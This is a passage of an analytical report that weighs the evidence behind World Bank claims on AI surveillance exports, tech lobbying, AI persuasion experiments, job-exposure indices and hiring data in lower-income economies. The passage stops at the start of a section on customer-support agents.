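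### Selling surveillance abroad

At least 75 countries were using AI surveillance by 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank cited by the World Bank. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports much more of this technology than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home.

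In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues found no sign that these countries buy other advanced Chinese technology at an unusual rate, as they might if they chose Chinese products just because they are cheap or come with loans. They also found no such pattern in the AI that countries import from the United States. They think that China's lead may come partly from its government's demand for surveillance and partly from the large government datasets that its companies can use. They also found that countries with little AI investment of their own were particularly likely to buy facial recognition from China.

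Imports of Chinese surveillance AI coincide with a wider decline in the quality of the buyer's institutions. This evidence is much weaker than that in the Chinese study because it shows only a correlation. A president who is already weakening the courts may buy surveillance software as part of the same plan, in which case the courts would have suffered even without the software.

The World Bank goes further and writes that these technologies suppress later unrest once autocracies and weak democracies deploy them. It cites the Chinese study, which doesn't measure how well the software works elsewhere. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, supplied Laos with a "Safe City" system in 2015, but the sale doesn't show whether police used the system against protesters or whether it worked. China had cameras, records of its citizens' faces and enough desk officers to follow up what the software found,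 which a poorer state with the software might lack. Surveillance tools also have ordinary uses. Brazil's federal police, for example, have used Israeli software to seize drug smugglers' assets.

### Lobbying by technology companies

In the United States, the number of firms lobbying on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, while lobbying on immigration stayed about the same. The World Bank took these figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks American lobbying. The AI total is rough at best because it combines the broad categories of science and technology, computing, and manufacturing. It could include a tyre maker that lobbied about factory rules, and a firm that lobbied in all three categories would be counted three times. The firms in the total were only 4 to 5 percent of all those that lobbied.

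*The Invisible Hand of Big Tech*, an investigation led by the Brazilian news outlet Agência Pública and the Latin American journalism centre CLIP, is the widest count of technology company lobbying outside the United States. Journalists worked on it for nine months in 13 countries, according to Agência Pública's *Big Tech's Invisible Hand*. They documented 2,977 attempts by 1,516 technology company representatives to influence officials in ten countries and the European Union, most of them between 2019 and June 2025 (totals quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigative report exposes Big Tech's invisible hand*). They used public records, freedom of information requests and interviews, so the count partly reflects how much each government discloses.

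Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) found 75 people in Brazil who handle government relations for 15 large technology companies, and it credits this network with repeatedly blocking regulation in Congress. That may be right, but some members of Congress would probably have opposed the bills anyway. A stronger test would trace changes in a bill's wording to drafts that companies had supplied. The companies were also lobbying about their whole business, which includes much more than AI.

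Governments can win these disputes too. Nigeria suspended Twitter in 2021 after a row over content moderation and political expression, and lifted the ban seven months later, when the company had accepted most of its demands. During the ban, Nigerians lost a place to criticise their government.

### Whether AI is more persuasive than people

According to the World Bank, at least 47 governments had used commentators to manipulate online discussions by 2023, and generative AI had been used in public debate in at least 16 countries. Whether AI could replace the commentators depends partly on how persuasive it is.

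*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants didn't know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader moved opinion than the control conversation did.

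| Persuader | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

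AI seems to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A messaging platform could therefore reduce AI's advantage by limiting the length and speed of messages. But even the limited AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, and a campaign can run many copies of it at once.

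In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Four to five months later, participants received another £1, and neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

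The changes in opinion also mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The experiments measured paid online participants' opinions on single policies, not how people voted. Voters can close a chat window, they hear from rival campaigns, and many already trust a party or a local leader. If one voter in 50 had such a conversation and the lasting effect was 1.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.04 points. That could matter in a very close race, but it is far from control over an election. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but its size is not yet known.

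The results may also differ in lower-income economies. Political campaigns in India and Brazil already rely heavily on WhatsApp, so text persuasion would fit in easily there. But all the participants were fluent in English, and AI works less well in many other languages. A long series of factual claims in poor Hausa, for example, might persuade very few people.

### Tools that help citizens watch the state

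Transparency International Ukraine, a campaign group, runs DOZORRO, which uses machine learning to look for suspicious government purchases. It flags irregular tenders in the public procurement system, a search few volunteers could do by hand, and passes citizens' complaints to regulators and the police. The World Bank reports that since 2017 the project has reviewed thousands of risky tenders and helped save billions of dollars. The savings are hard to verify because any estimate depends on what the government would have paid otherwise.

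DOZORRO depends on Ukraine publishing its tenders and on officials acting on complaints. Public records are useful even under governments much less open to criticism. Beraja and colleagues could study police surveillance in China only because the finance ministry publishes contracts. Simpler digital tools can also help. In South Africa, people who received fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months got better at spotting new misinformation, especially when they were paid to read the checks.

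### What this means for the arguments about power

The Chinese study is good evidence that AI can make protest harder, even when the AI is ordinary facial recognition rather than a frontier system. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, so the study also supports the argument that competition between AI sellers does little to restrain a powerful buyer.

The study is less informative about revolution, which matters most in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites share power. Most of the incidents were small and local, and the weather could affect whether they happened. Software that prevents one in four of them might be useless against a crowd of a million in the capital, or it might keep that crowd from gathering by identifying organisers early. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they cover too few years to show lock-in.

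Lobbying records show that technology companies try hard to influence governments, and persuasion experiments show that AI can change opinions for a while. Both findings are relevant to the claim that companies could gain political influence without a coup, but a company using its own AI to change a country's laws remains a conjecture. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to AI, because the suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. That influence would affect lower-income economies most, since foreign companies supply most of their AI.

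## Estimates of which jobs AI could do

Whether AI displaces workers depends partly on how much of their work it can do. Economists estimate this by listing the tasks in each occupation, judging how well AI could do each one, and counting the people in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to the World Bank, generative AI, which produces text, images, speech and computer code, could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income countries. These percentages measure exposure and don't predict how many employers will adopt the technology.

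### From single tasks to whole countries

The World Bank's percentages rest on an index that the ILO built with NASK, a Polish state research institute. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, describe the method. They started with the Polish government's list of occupations, which contains 29,753 tasks and is about ten times as detailed as the international list. Then they worked in five steps:

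1. Three AI models gave every task a score from 0 (generative AI can't do it) to 1 (generative AI can do it without a person). The models disagreed too much for the researchers to know which one to follow.
2. About 1,600 employed people in Poland rated a representative sample of 2,861 tasks. Each person used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate 35 tasks from their own broad group of occupations.
3. A smaller group of Polish and international experts rated a selection of tasks, discussed them over several rounds, and settled the largest disagreements with the survey by hand.
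4. The researchers gave these human scores to an AI model, which used them to score all the Polish tasks and then the 3,123 tasks in the international classification of 436 occupations.
5. For each occupation, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the task scores.

Invented scores for a call-centre agent like Perlah might be 0.85 for logging a call, 0.80 for answering a routine question, 0.75 for looking up an account, 0.60 for passing a difficult case to the right department, and 0.40 for calming an angry customer. The mean is 0.68 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. With these scores, AI could do most of the job, and no task is completely out of its reach.

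The index sorts exposed occupations into four gradients. Jobs in gradient 4 score high on nearly all their tasks, so AI is most likely to automate them. Perlah's invented scores would put her near the top of this scale. Jobs in gradient 1 have a low average score and a wide spread, so AI could do a few of the tasks but a person would still have to do the rest. AI is more likely to augment these jobs. A 2025 analysis of American data by Hampole and colleagues gives some support to this approach. It found that demand for workers fell where average exposure was high and rose where the scores were more spread out.

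The mean gives every task the same weight, however long it takes. If Perlah spent 60 percent of her day on angry customers and 10 percent on each of the other tasks, the mean weighted by time would be 0.54. If AI took over the routine calls, she would spend a larger share of her day on the difficult ones.

The last stage is to count how many people work in each occupation in each country. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, did this for 135 countries that together have about two-thirds of the world's workers. Some countries publish only broad occupational groups, such as "clerks". For these, the researchers used average scores from a country similar in job mix, internet use, region, income and population.

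The scores depend partly on workers' opinions, and a worker may know a task well without knowing what AI can do. Poles in manual and technical occupations answered "don't know" about twice as often as others. The researchers tried to correct for this by describing generative AI to everyone before the survey, but their description covered only writing, translation, speech, programming and images, and left out AI agents. The three AI models used in the first step were also those available at the end of 2024. The scores are therefore probably too low for office work that AI agents can now do from start to finish.

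### Why the headline numbers differ

According to a World Bank (2026) press release, AI could also make an estimated 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries more productive without replacing the worker, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. In a lower-income economy with 20 million workers, about 3.2 million jobs could become more productive and 900,000 would be at risk of automation.

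In *Gen-AI*, an IMF paper published in January 2024, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues estimated that AI would affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide.

| Estimate | Jobs counted | Poorer countries | Rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2025 | Any exposure to generative AI | 11% low-income, 20% lower-middle, 25% upper-middle | 34% |
| World Bank, 2026 | At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
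| World Bank, 2026 | Likely to gain | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024 | Any exposure to AI | 26% low-income, 40% emerging (IMF groupings) | 60% |

The first two sources largely agree, because the World Bank's two shares for rich countries add up to 32.9 percent. They differ mainly in which figures they emphasize. Gmyrek and colleagues stress that only 3.3 percent of the world's workers are in gradient 4 and that most exposed jobs will change rather than disappear. The World Bank uses definitions from Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, who group gradients 3 and 4 as the jobs at higher risk of automation, which gives about 8 percent worldwide.

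The IMF's figures are higher for several reasons. They cover AI in general, whereas the ILO considered only generative AI. They also measure how much AI applications overlap with the abilities a job requires, such as understanding speech. The IMF's wider low-income group probably also raises its share for the poorest countries.

Estimates also differ because researchers use different cutoffs for counting a job as exposed. Suppose four occupations with equal numbers of workers have exposure scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.3, three-quarters of workers are exposed, but with a cutoff of 0.7, only a quarter are. The World Bank compared six common measures and found correlations between them of 0.55 to 0.91, so they rank occupations in a broadly similar order even though their totals are far apart. Country rankings are also fairly consistent. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber,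 in *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, studied 25 countries with 3.5 billion people and likewise found that exposure was lowest in low-income countries and highest in high-income ones.

Cazzaniga and colleagues then asked which exposed jobs AI would probably support, given the social, ethical and physical setting of the work. A judge mostly reads and writes, for example, but people may not accept a verdict from a machine. They estimated that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies, or around 30 percent of all jobs there, could suffer. That is twice the World Bank's figure for high-income countries, which shows how uncertain the division between automation and augmentation still is.

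### Clerks, women and graduates

Clerical workers are the most exposed group in the ILO index, and many of them are women. In upper-middle-income countries, 10 percent of working women and 6 percent of working men are in jobs at higher risk of automation, according to Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler. In high-income countries, the shares are 17 percent for women and 11 percent for men. In low-income countries, both shares are below 3 percent, since few people have office jobs.

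The evidence on age is less clear. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that in upper-middle-income countries, 10.4 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 were in jobs at higher risk of automation, compared with 4.3 percent of those aged 56 to 65. Demombynes and colleagues found that exposure hardly differed by age in developing countries. Their measure covers all kinds of exposure, including exposure to augmentation, which varies much less with age than exposure to automation.

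Workers' exposure to AI depends more on their education than on the country they live in. About 32.5 percent of college graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7 percent in high-income countries. National averages differ much more because low-income countries have few graduates. A graduate in Dakar may therefore face nearly the same exposure as one in Paris, but have far fewer other formal jobs to apply for.

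Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler worry that AI could close off clerical jobs, a route to better work, before most people in poorer countries have had the chance to use it. In today's rich countries, these jobs helped bring women into paid employment and gave many families their first secure salary. The researchers compare this possible loss with premature deindustrialisation, in which countries lose factory jobs before becoming rich. The 4.5 percent average doesn't include this kind of harm because it counts only existing jobs.

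### Workers without electricity, internet or a smartphone

Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI don't account for whether people can use it, so they overstate both the risk and the benefit to workers in places with poor infrastructure. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only about 10 percent of the people in those jobs have internet access, so about 1.2 percent of all workers have an exposed job and are online. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them have internet access.

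The gap in internet access between richer and poorer countries is widest in the jobs that AI could augment. Shop assistants, for example, could use AI to manage stock or answer customers. They make up 6.7 percent of workers in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all the Polish assistants have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent of those in Guinea-Bissau. The few people in low-income countries whose jobs AI could automate mostly work in offices that already have internet access. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler conclude that poorer countries may experience disruption from AI sooner than productivity gains.

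That conclusion is plausible for clerks, but the internet data are a rough guide. The surveys mostly measure access at home or for personal use, but an employer who wants to automate a job needs only its own connection. Self-employed traders do have to pay for theirs. For 18 of the countries, the researchers had to predict access from people's age, education, occupation and similar characteristics, using a model that was right 83 percent of the time where they could check it.

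The World Bank found that 21 percent of Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand were using some form of AI, mostly chatbots on mobile phones. However, the survey left out informal businesses, and many people in poorer countries have only a basic phone that can't run a chatbot app. Some of them could still get part of the benefit through AI advice delivered by text message or voice call.

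### The same job title in a poorer country

The indices assume that people with the same job title do the same tasks everywhere. An accountant in Warsaw may spend the day analysing data, while one in a small Ghanaian firm may copy receipts into a ledger and collect payments in person. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler tested this assumption with skills surveys from 46 countries. They found that workers in developing countries do much less analytical work, such as reading and creative thinking, even in occupations with high exposure scores. The indices therefore probably overstate what generative AI could do in these countries.

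One weakness of their test is that the surveys in richer and poorer countries recorded tasks on different scales, so the researchers used answers about computer use to estimate the other tasks in the poorer countries. A teacher who reads a lot, but on paper, would appear to read less than she does. The tasks in a job can also change quickly. If the Ghanaian firm started keeping its accounts on a computer, its accountant's work would become more like the work in Warsaw, and more exposed to AI.

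### Scenarios for 2035

The World Bank's projections for 2035 depend mainly on whether AI becomes able to do physical work. In the moderate scenario, which the bank considers most likely, 2.5 percent of the occupations that AI can't yet affect become exposed each year. About 25 percent of employment in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed by 2035. If these countries also moved into office-type services at the pace needed to match today's rich countries within 40 years, the share would be just above 30 percent.

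In the advanced scenario, AI spreads to routine manual work and 10 percent of the remaining occupations become exposed each year. By 2035, three-quarters of occupations and more than half of all workers in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed, including many in farming and manufacturing. To reach three-quarters at that rate, about 28 percent of occupations must already be exposed today. In the moderate scenario, that share would rise to about 44 percent, but only 25 percent of workers would be exposed, because most people in poorer countries work in the occupations that AI would reach last.

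The bank's figures are not fully consistent. It says exposure in low- and middle-income countries is about half the level in high-income countries, where it is about a third. That implies about 17 percent, but the headline shares of 4.5 and 16.2 percent add up to 20.7 percent. The bank also says rapid technical progress would quadruple exposure, but a rise from 17 percent to a little over 50 percent is only a threefold increase. The scenarios use data from 48 countries and the headline shares use data from 137, which may explain part of the difference. The scenarios are best read as a rough range because the annual rates of 2.5 and 10 percent are illustrative assumptions.

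The bank modelled adoption separately, using the share of people who use ChatGPT. If adoption follows the path of the internet, it would rise more than tenfold in low- and middle-income countries by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries would widen from 24 to 46 percentage points. If poorer countries caught up completely by 2055, their adoption in 2035 would be nearly 20 times today's level. If that growth were linear and reached the bank's endpoint of 95 percent in 2055, adoption would be about 33 percent in 2035, so today's level must be below 2 percent.

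The World Bank concludes that adoption will matter more than technical progress, because adoption could grow twentyfold while exposure grows fourfold. This comparison is weak, since almost any share that starts below 2 percent can grow twentyfold. The starting figure also understates overall AI use because it leaves out people who use other chatbots, including most users in China, which has the largest workforce in the group. The conclusion may still be right, but the large gap between what AI could already do and what firms in poorer countries use it for is better evidence for it.

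The exposure scenarios also leave out the cost of robots, so they probably overstate the near-term risk to low-paid farm labourers.

### Jobs that depend on customers abroad

The indices treat jobs like Perlah's, which a foreign client could automate from abroad, the same as jobs that serve local customers. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out trade links between countries, and the ILO index scores each occupation regardless of who buys the work.

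The indices also miss people whose own tasks AI can't do but whose income depends on exposed workers. A cook who sells lunch outside Perlah's call centre would count as having little or no exposure, but she would lose most of her customers if it closed.

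## Job advertisements, employment and freelance-platform data

Job advertisements give one of the earliest signs that employers are hiring fewer people, because an employer that expects to need fewer workers can stop advertising long before it dismisses anyone. Exposure estimates can't show whether this has started. Much of the evidence comes from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements in more than 100 countries. Researchers compare advertisements for jobs that are more exposed to AI with those for less exposed jobs, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

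### How the comparisons work

Suppose a country had 1,000 advertisements a month for clerks and 1,000 for electricians before an AI model was released. Two years later, it had 700 for clerks and 800 for electricians. Advertisements for clerks fell by 30 percent, but those for electricians, whose work AI can hardly do, fell by 20 percent, so hiring was probably falling for other reasons too. Economists using a method called difference-in-differences would attribute only the 10-point difference to AI.

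The method assumes that both kinds of job would have followed the same path without AI. Researchers can partly check this with an event study, which measures the gap between the two in each quarter before and after the release. AI is a plausible cause if the gap was steady until late 2022 and then widened, but if it was already widening in 2021, something else was probably happening.

Higher interest rates could also cause a fall in job advertisements that looks like an effect of ChatGPT. Central banks raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many software companies and start-ups, which rely on investors' money, cut back on hiring. These companies employ many programmers, marketers and analysts, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI.

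The end of the pandemic hiring boom can also distort comparisons of job advertisements before and after ChatGPT's release. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (2026), Cerina, Nobili and Rosso found that advertisements for junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell much more than those for senior jobs after the release. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute this gap to AI, but it had opened in 2021–22 and didn't change abruptly at the release. It disappeared once they accounted for how suited the jobs were to remote work. Their estimate of the overall fall in advertisements was much more robust, and the fall was concentrated where people were using language models. The study is therefore better evidence that AI reduces hiring than that it reduces junior hiring most.

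Online advertisements also leave out most jobs in lower-income economies. A farmer who needs help with the harvest asks the neighbours, and a shopkeeper hires a cousin. For some of its figures, the World Bank weights each country's advertisements based on its number of wage and salaried workers, but weighting can't add jobs that employers never advertise. If online advertisements covered one job in twenty, a 10 percent fall in advertisements might be only a 0.5 percent fall in all hiring. This is less of a problem for measuring displacement in offices, which are more likely to recruit online.

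The comparison also measures only the gap between jobs. If a bank hires fewer clerks and more security guards, the gap exaggerates the total loss. If the bank's cutbacks also put nearby cooks and drivers out of work, the gap understates the loss.

Researchers disagree even about the United States, where the data are much better. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, found that hiring had slowed since 2022 but saw little sign that AI had caused a separate fall. The Dallas Fed found that Texas firms more exposed to AI had cut their job advertisements by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable, although *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found a 12 percent fall among workers aged 22 to 24 in the most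 exposed industries and states. Part of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different groups, and an average across all occupations can be steady while a small group of workers does badly.

### Advertisements in 84 economies

Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu and colleagues (2026) compared job advertisements across countries in a background paper for the World Bank. According to the Bank, they used data from 84 economies, half of them high-income, between 2021 and 2025. In high-income countries, advertisements for jobs that AI can easily replace fell clearly after ChatGPT's release. In the other 42 economies, the fall was much smaller and not statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

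The bank attributes the difference mainly to adoption, since employers that don't use AI have less reason to stop hiring. Its survey of firms supports this. Among firms with at least 20 workers, 42 percent in the United States used AI agents or automated workflows, compared with 14 percent in six lower-income economies. Among smaller firms, the shares were 14 and 8 percent. Workers would lose some of this protection as more firms adopt AI, and the bank warns that displacement could intensify. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria already report about as much AI use as American firms, though not necessarily of the same kind, so displacement by local employers might appear there early.

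A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that nothing happened. If advertisements had fallen by 3 percent but the estimate could be wrong by 4 points in either direction, the study could easily miss the fall. The average also combines very different countries. If advertisements fell by 10 percent in eight of the 42 economies and didn't change in the rest, the average fall would be 1.9 percent.

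The clearer result for rich countries also needs some caution. Huang and colleagues' data start in 2021, leaving less than two years before ChatGPT's release to check whether exposed jobs were already following a different trend. Those years were also the height of the pandemic hiring boom, and Cerina and colleagues found that the gap between junior and senior jobs opened during that boom.

Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* that the preferred version of the calculation controls for how exposed each job's tasks are to AI. This should help separate jobs that AI might take over from jobs in which it mostly helps the worker. A World Bank team has confirmed that the code produces the published figures, but other researchers can't easily repeat the work because Lightcast doesn't allow the bank to share the advertisements.

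### South Asia and China

The World Bank has more detailed evidence from South Asia, where it followed 196,202 firms that had advertised jobs before ChatGPT's release. It reports that after the release, advertisements by a firm at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI fell 1.6 percent relative to those by a firm at the 25th percentile.

Job advertisements fell more among firms with strong foreign connections, especially affiliates of multinational companies based outside South Asia. The bank's explanation is that multinationals can easily move automated work across borders. For example, an insurance company in Chicago that automates claims handling in Hyderabad could run the software from Chicago and bring the remaining work home. Local firms, defined as those without foreign customers, cut their advertisements less, perhaps because they have been slower to adopt AI.

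This pattern fits the idea that displacement can start in a customer's country. But affiliates of American technology companies were also hurt when their parent companies cut hiring after the pandemic, and American interest rates probably affected local firms less. Comparing more and less exposed firms removes only the part of the slump that affected both equally. A better test would compare affiliates in the same industry whose parent companies used different amounts of AI.

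In its other South Asian estimate, which is much larger, the bank found that generative AI had reduced monthly advertisements by about 20 percent for the most exposed white-collar jobs, where AI can readily substitute for the worker. Such a fall may barely change total advertising. If one advertisement in ten is for such a job, the total falls by only 2 percent.

When job advertisements fall by 20 percent, employment can take years to fall by the same proportion. For example, a call centre with 1,000 agents that loses 30 percent of its staff every year normally hires 300 people a year to replace them. If it hires only 240 a year, it has 940 agents after one year, about 870 after three, and eventually about 800. The centre need not dismiss anyone. The applicants it would otherwise have hired lose out, and they would not appear in redundancy records.

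Job advertisements can fall without any loss of jobs, for example when fewer workers quit because they are nervous about finding other work. If only 24 percent of a call centre's 1,000 agents leave each year, the centre can stay the same size by hiring 240. Payroll records can show whether jobs were lost, but few lower-income economies have records as complete and timely as those in the United States.

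AI is also creating some new demand for workers. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports that the AI-related share of job advertisements in the region rose from 2.9 percent to 6.5 percent between January 2023 and March 2025. Jobs there that require AI skills pay nearly 30 percent more than other professional jobs, according to a World Bank press release (2025). The increase could reflect the reinstatement effect, but the share also rises when an employer adds "experience with ChatGPT" to an advertisement for an accountant it would have hired anyway.

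The new jobs are also hard for many displaced workers to get. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40 percent of AI-related advertisements in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, and a clerk would usually need a lot of training for these jobs. In the first half of 2025, the share of jobs requiring AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones, so slow adoption has limited both the gains and the losses.

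A study of online job advertisements in China from 2018 to 2024 found that generative AI had displaced workers, according to the World Bank. Entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers were most affected, particularly in larger and richer cities. Local employers probably accounted for a larger share of the displacement than in South Asia, because China has its own AI companies and a large domestic market.

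This finding is harder to check than the others because the bank calls the effects "nontrivial" without giving their size, and the paper it cites is about American job advertisements. The Chinese government tightened its regulation of technology companies from late 2020, and the property market began to slump in 2021. Both probably reduced graduate hiring in the cities where AI use was growing fastest.

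### Freelance platforms

Freelance platforms, where clients post short jobs and people in many countries bid for them, could show the effects of AI sooner than advertisements for permanent jobs, because a client who needs a product description can use a chatbot instead of posting the job, without ending anyone's contract. Many of the freelancers live in lower-income economies and work for clients in rich ones.

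In principle, AI could also bring more work to workers in lower-income economies. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) explains that AI can pass on experts' know-how to less experienced workers, which might encourage clients to send more work to countries with lower wages. But experienced workers could use AI for the simple tasks they used to give to beginners abroad. The report cites Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) and another study in support of this second possibility.

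Studies disagree about how AI affects work sent abroad. The World Bank cites Stapleton and O'Kane (2021), who found that AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries, and Bastos and Nayyar (2026), who found no measurable effect. Betai and Chen (2026) found that AI displaced services that clients outsource through online platforms.

These results may be more compatible than they seem. Stapleton and O'Kane's paper came out before ChatGPT, so it covers older kinds of AI. Bastos and Nayyar studied American trade in services, which includes large industries, such as finance, where the loss of some small writing jobs would hardly be noticeable. Betai and Chen studied a part of the market where AI can replace people especially easily. Their result is the most relevant to freelancers, but it would be a mistake to apply it to all service exports.

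The World Bank's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size for each skill or country, which also matters. Suppose clients post 100 writing jobs a week, freelancers in lower-income economies get 50 of them, and AI then takes over 30 of the 100. The table shows two ways the remaining 70 could be shared.

| Writing jobs a week | Before AI | AI helps freelancers in lower-income economies write better English | AI replaces the cheapest work |
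|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers in lower-income economies | 50 | 49 | 20 |
| Freelancers in rich countries | 50 | 21 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The platform loses 30 percent of its jobs in both cases, but freelancers in lower-income economies lose almost none of their work in the first and 60 percent in the second. Even in the first case, they could earn less. If writers who had lost work bid for the remaining jobs and pushed pay down by 20 percent, the 49 jobs these freelancers kept would bring in about 22 percent less than their original 50.

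Skill matters within occupations as well as between them. Beginners tend to get the simple jobs that clients can most easily give to a chatbot, and they need those jobs to earn the ratings that lead to better ones. An established translator might keep her clients while a newcomer never gets started. Total earnings on a platform could then stay steady for a few years before the shortage of experienced freelancers became visible.

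AI has also created hundreds of thousands of low-paid gig jobs, such as labelling the data that companies use to train models, according to the World Bank's 2025 report. A translator who turned to this work would still count as employed, even if she earned much less.

### Employment growth and employers' expectations

Employment records look much more reassuring than job advertisements. Between 2012 and 2023, the share of workers in low- and middle-income countries who were in the most exposed quarter of sectors rose by at least 1 percentage point over ten years, according to the World Bank. The share in the least exposed quarter fell by about 4 points. The pattern was similar in high-income countries.

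But nearly all of this growth happened before ChatGPT, and the data end about a year after its release, so the figures are useful mainly as a baseline. They show that AI is entering sectors that were gaining workers. If the most exposed sectors gain 2 points instead of the 3 they would have gained without AI, they will have fewer jobs because of AI even though they are still growing.

Sectors are also much broader than occupations. A bank that hires five loan officers and loses three clerk jobs adds to employment in an exposed sector, but the people who would have applied for the clerk jobs may not qualify as loan officers.

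In the World Bank's survey of more than 4,200 firms, those in both the United States and the six lower-income economies expected AI to increase their number of employees by an average of 6 to 7 percent over three years. Few expected to cut jobs. Employers know their own plans better than researchers do, so this is evidence against the displacement claim.

These expectations are hard to reconcile, though. Firms in the six lower-income economies also expected AI to raise their output by 11 percent with the same number of workers. If they hired 6 to 7 percent more people as well, their output would rise by about 18 percent, and they would have to sell all of it. They can't all do that by taking customers from their rivals.

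Customers would therefore have to buy much more in total. If firms passed on the whole gain, prices would fall by about 10 percent, and the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.6 for sales to rise by 18 percent. But material costs and rent would not fall in the same way, so prices would fall less and the elasticity would have to be higher. Demand might respond that strongly in some industries, but this is a strong assumption for a whole economy. Sales could also rise if incomes grew, but the survey covered only the effects of AI.

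Firms in the lower-income economies were also very uncertain. They expected AI to raise output by 2 percent if it developed slowly and by 21 percent if it developed quickly, while American firms gave a much narrower range of 3 to 8 percent. The six-country average weights each country equally, so Jordan's 358 firms count as much as India's 1,355.

The survey could also miss displacement that starts abroad, because its questions to employers covered the effects of adopting AI but not their clients' plans. It could miss jobs lost when firms close during the three years too, since few managers would predict that their own company will close.

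### How small averages can hide large losses

These findings can all be true at once. A hypothetical lower-income economy has 20 million workers, and 200,000 of them serve foreign clients in office jobs that AI could easily take over. If 30 percent of these office workers leave their jobs each year, employers normally hire 60,000 replacements. A 20 percent fall in hiring would then mean 12,000 fewer openings in the first year.

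The 12,000 missing jobs are 0.06 percent of the workforce, too few for most national surveys to detect. Employment in exposed sectors would still rise if schools, clinics and banks hired 15,000 more people. Most firms would truthfully say that they expected to grow. But if 120,000 graduates were looking for their first job that year, there would be one missing job for every ten of them.

The unemployment rate might not change either, because many of those graduates would take lower-paid or informal work. Some would work below their qualifications, and they might push people with less education out of the better informal jobs.

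The South Asian evidence makes losses of this kind plausible, though the foreign hiring slump may account for part of the 20 percent fall. The evidence that AI has already reduced employment across lower-income economies is much weaker. If losses were spreading, advertisements should also start to fall at local firms without foreign customers, and the gap between rich and poor countries in Huang and colleagues' results should narrow as more firms adopt AI. The slump would look like the better explanation if hiring at multinational affiliates recovered when interest rates fell, while their use of AI kept growing.

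## Experiments with workers and small businesses

Changes in job advertisements can have causes other than AI, such as the slump in American technology hiring. An experiment can rule out most of these, because a slump affects people with and without the AI tool alike. Two of the best-known field studies of generative AI involve many people in lower-income economies, and their results differ on who benefits. In one, the tool mostly helped the least skilled customer-support agents, while in the other, an AI adviser harmed weak Kenyan businesses and may have helped strong ones.

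### Customer-support agents

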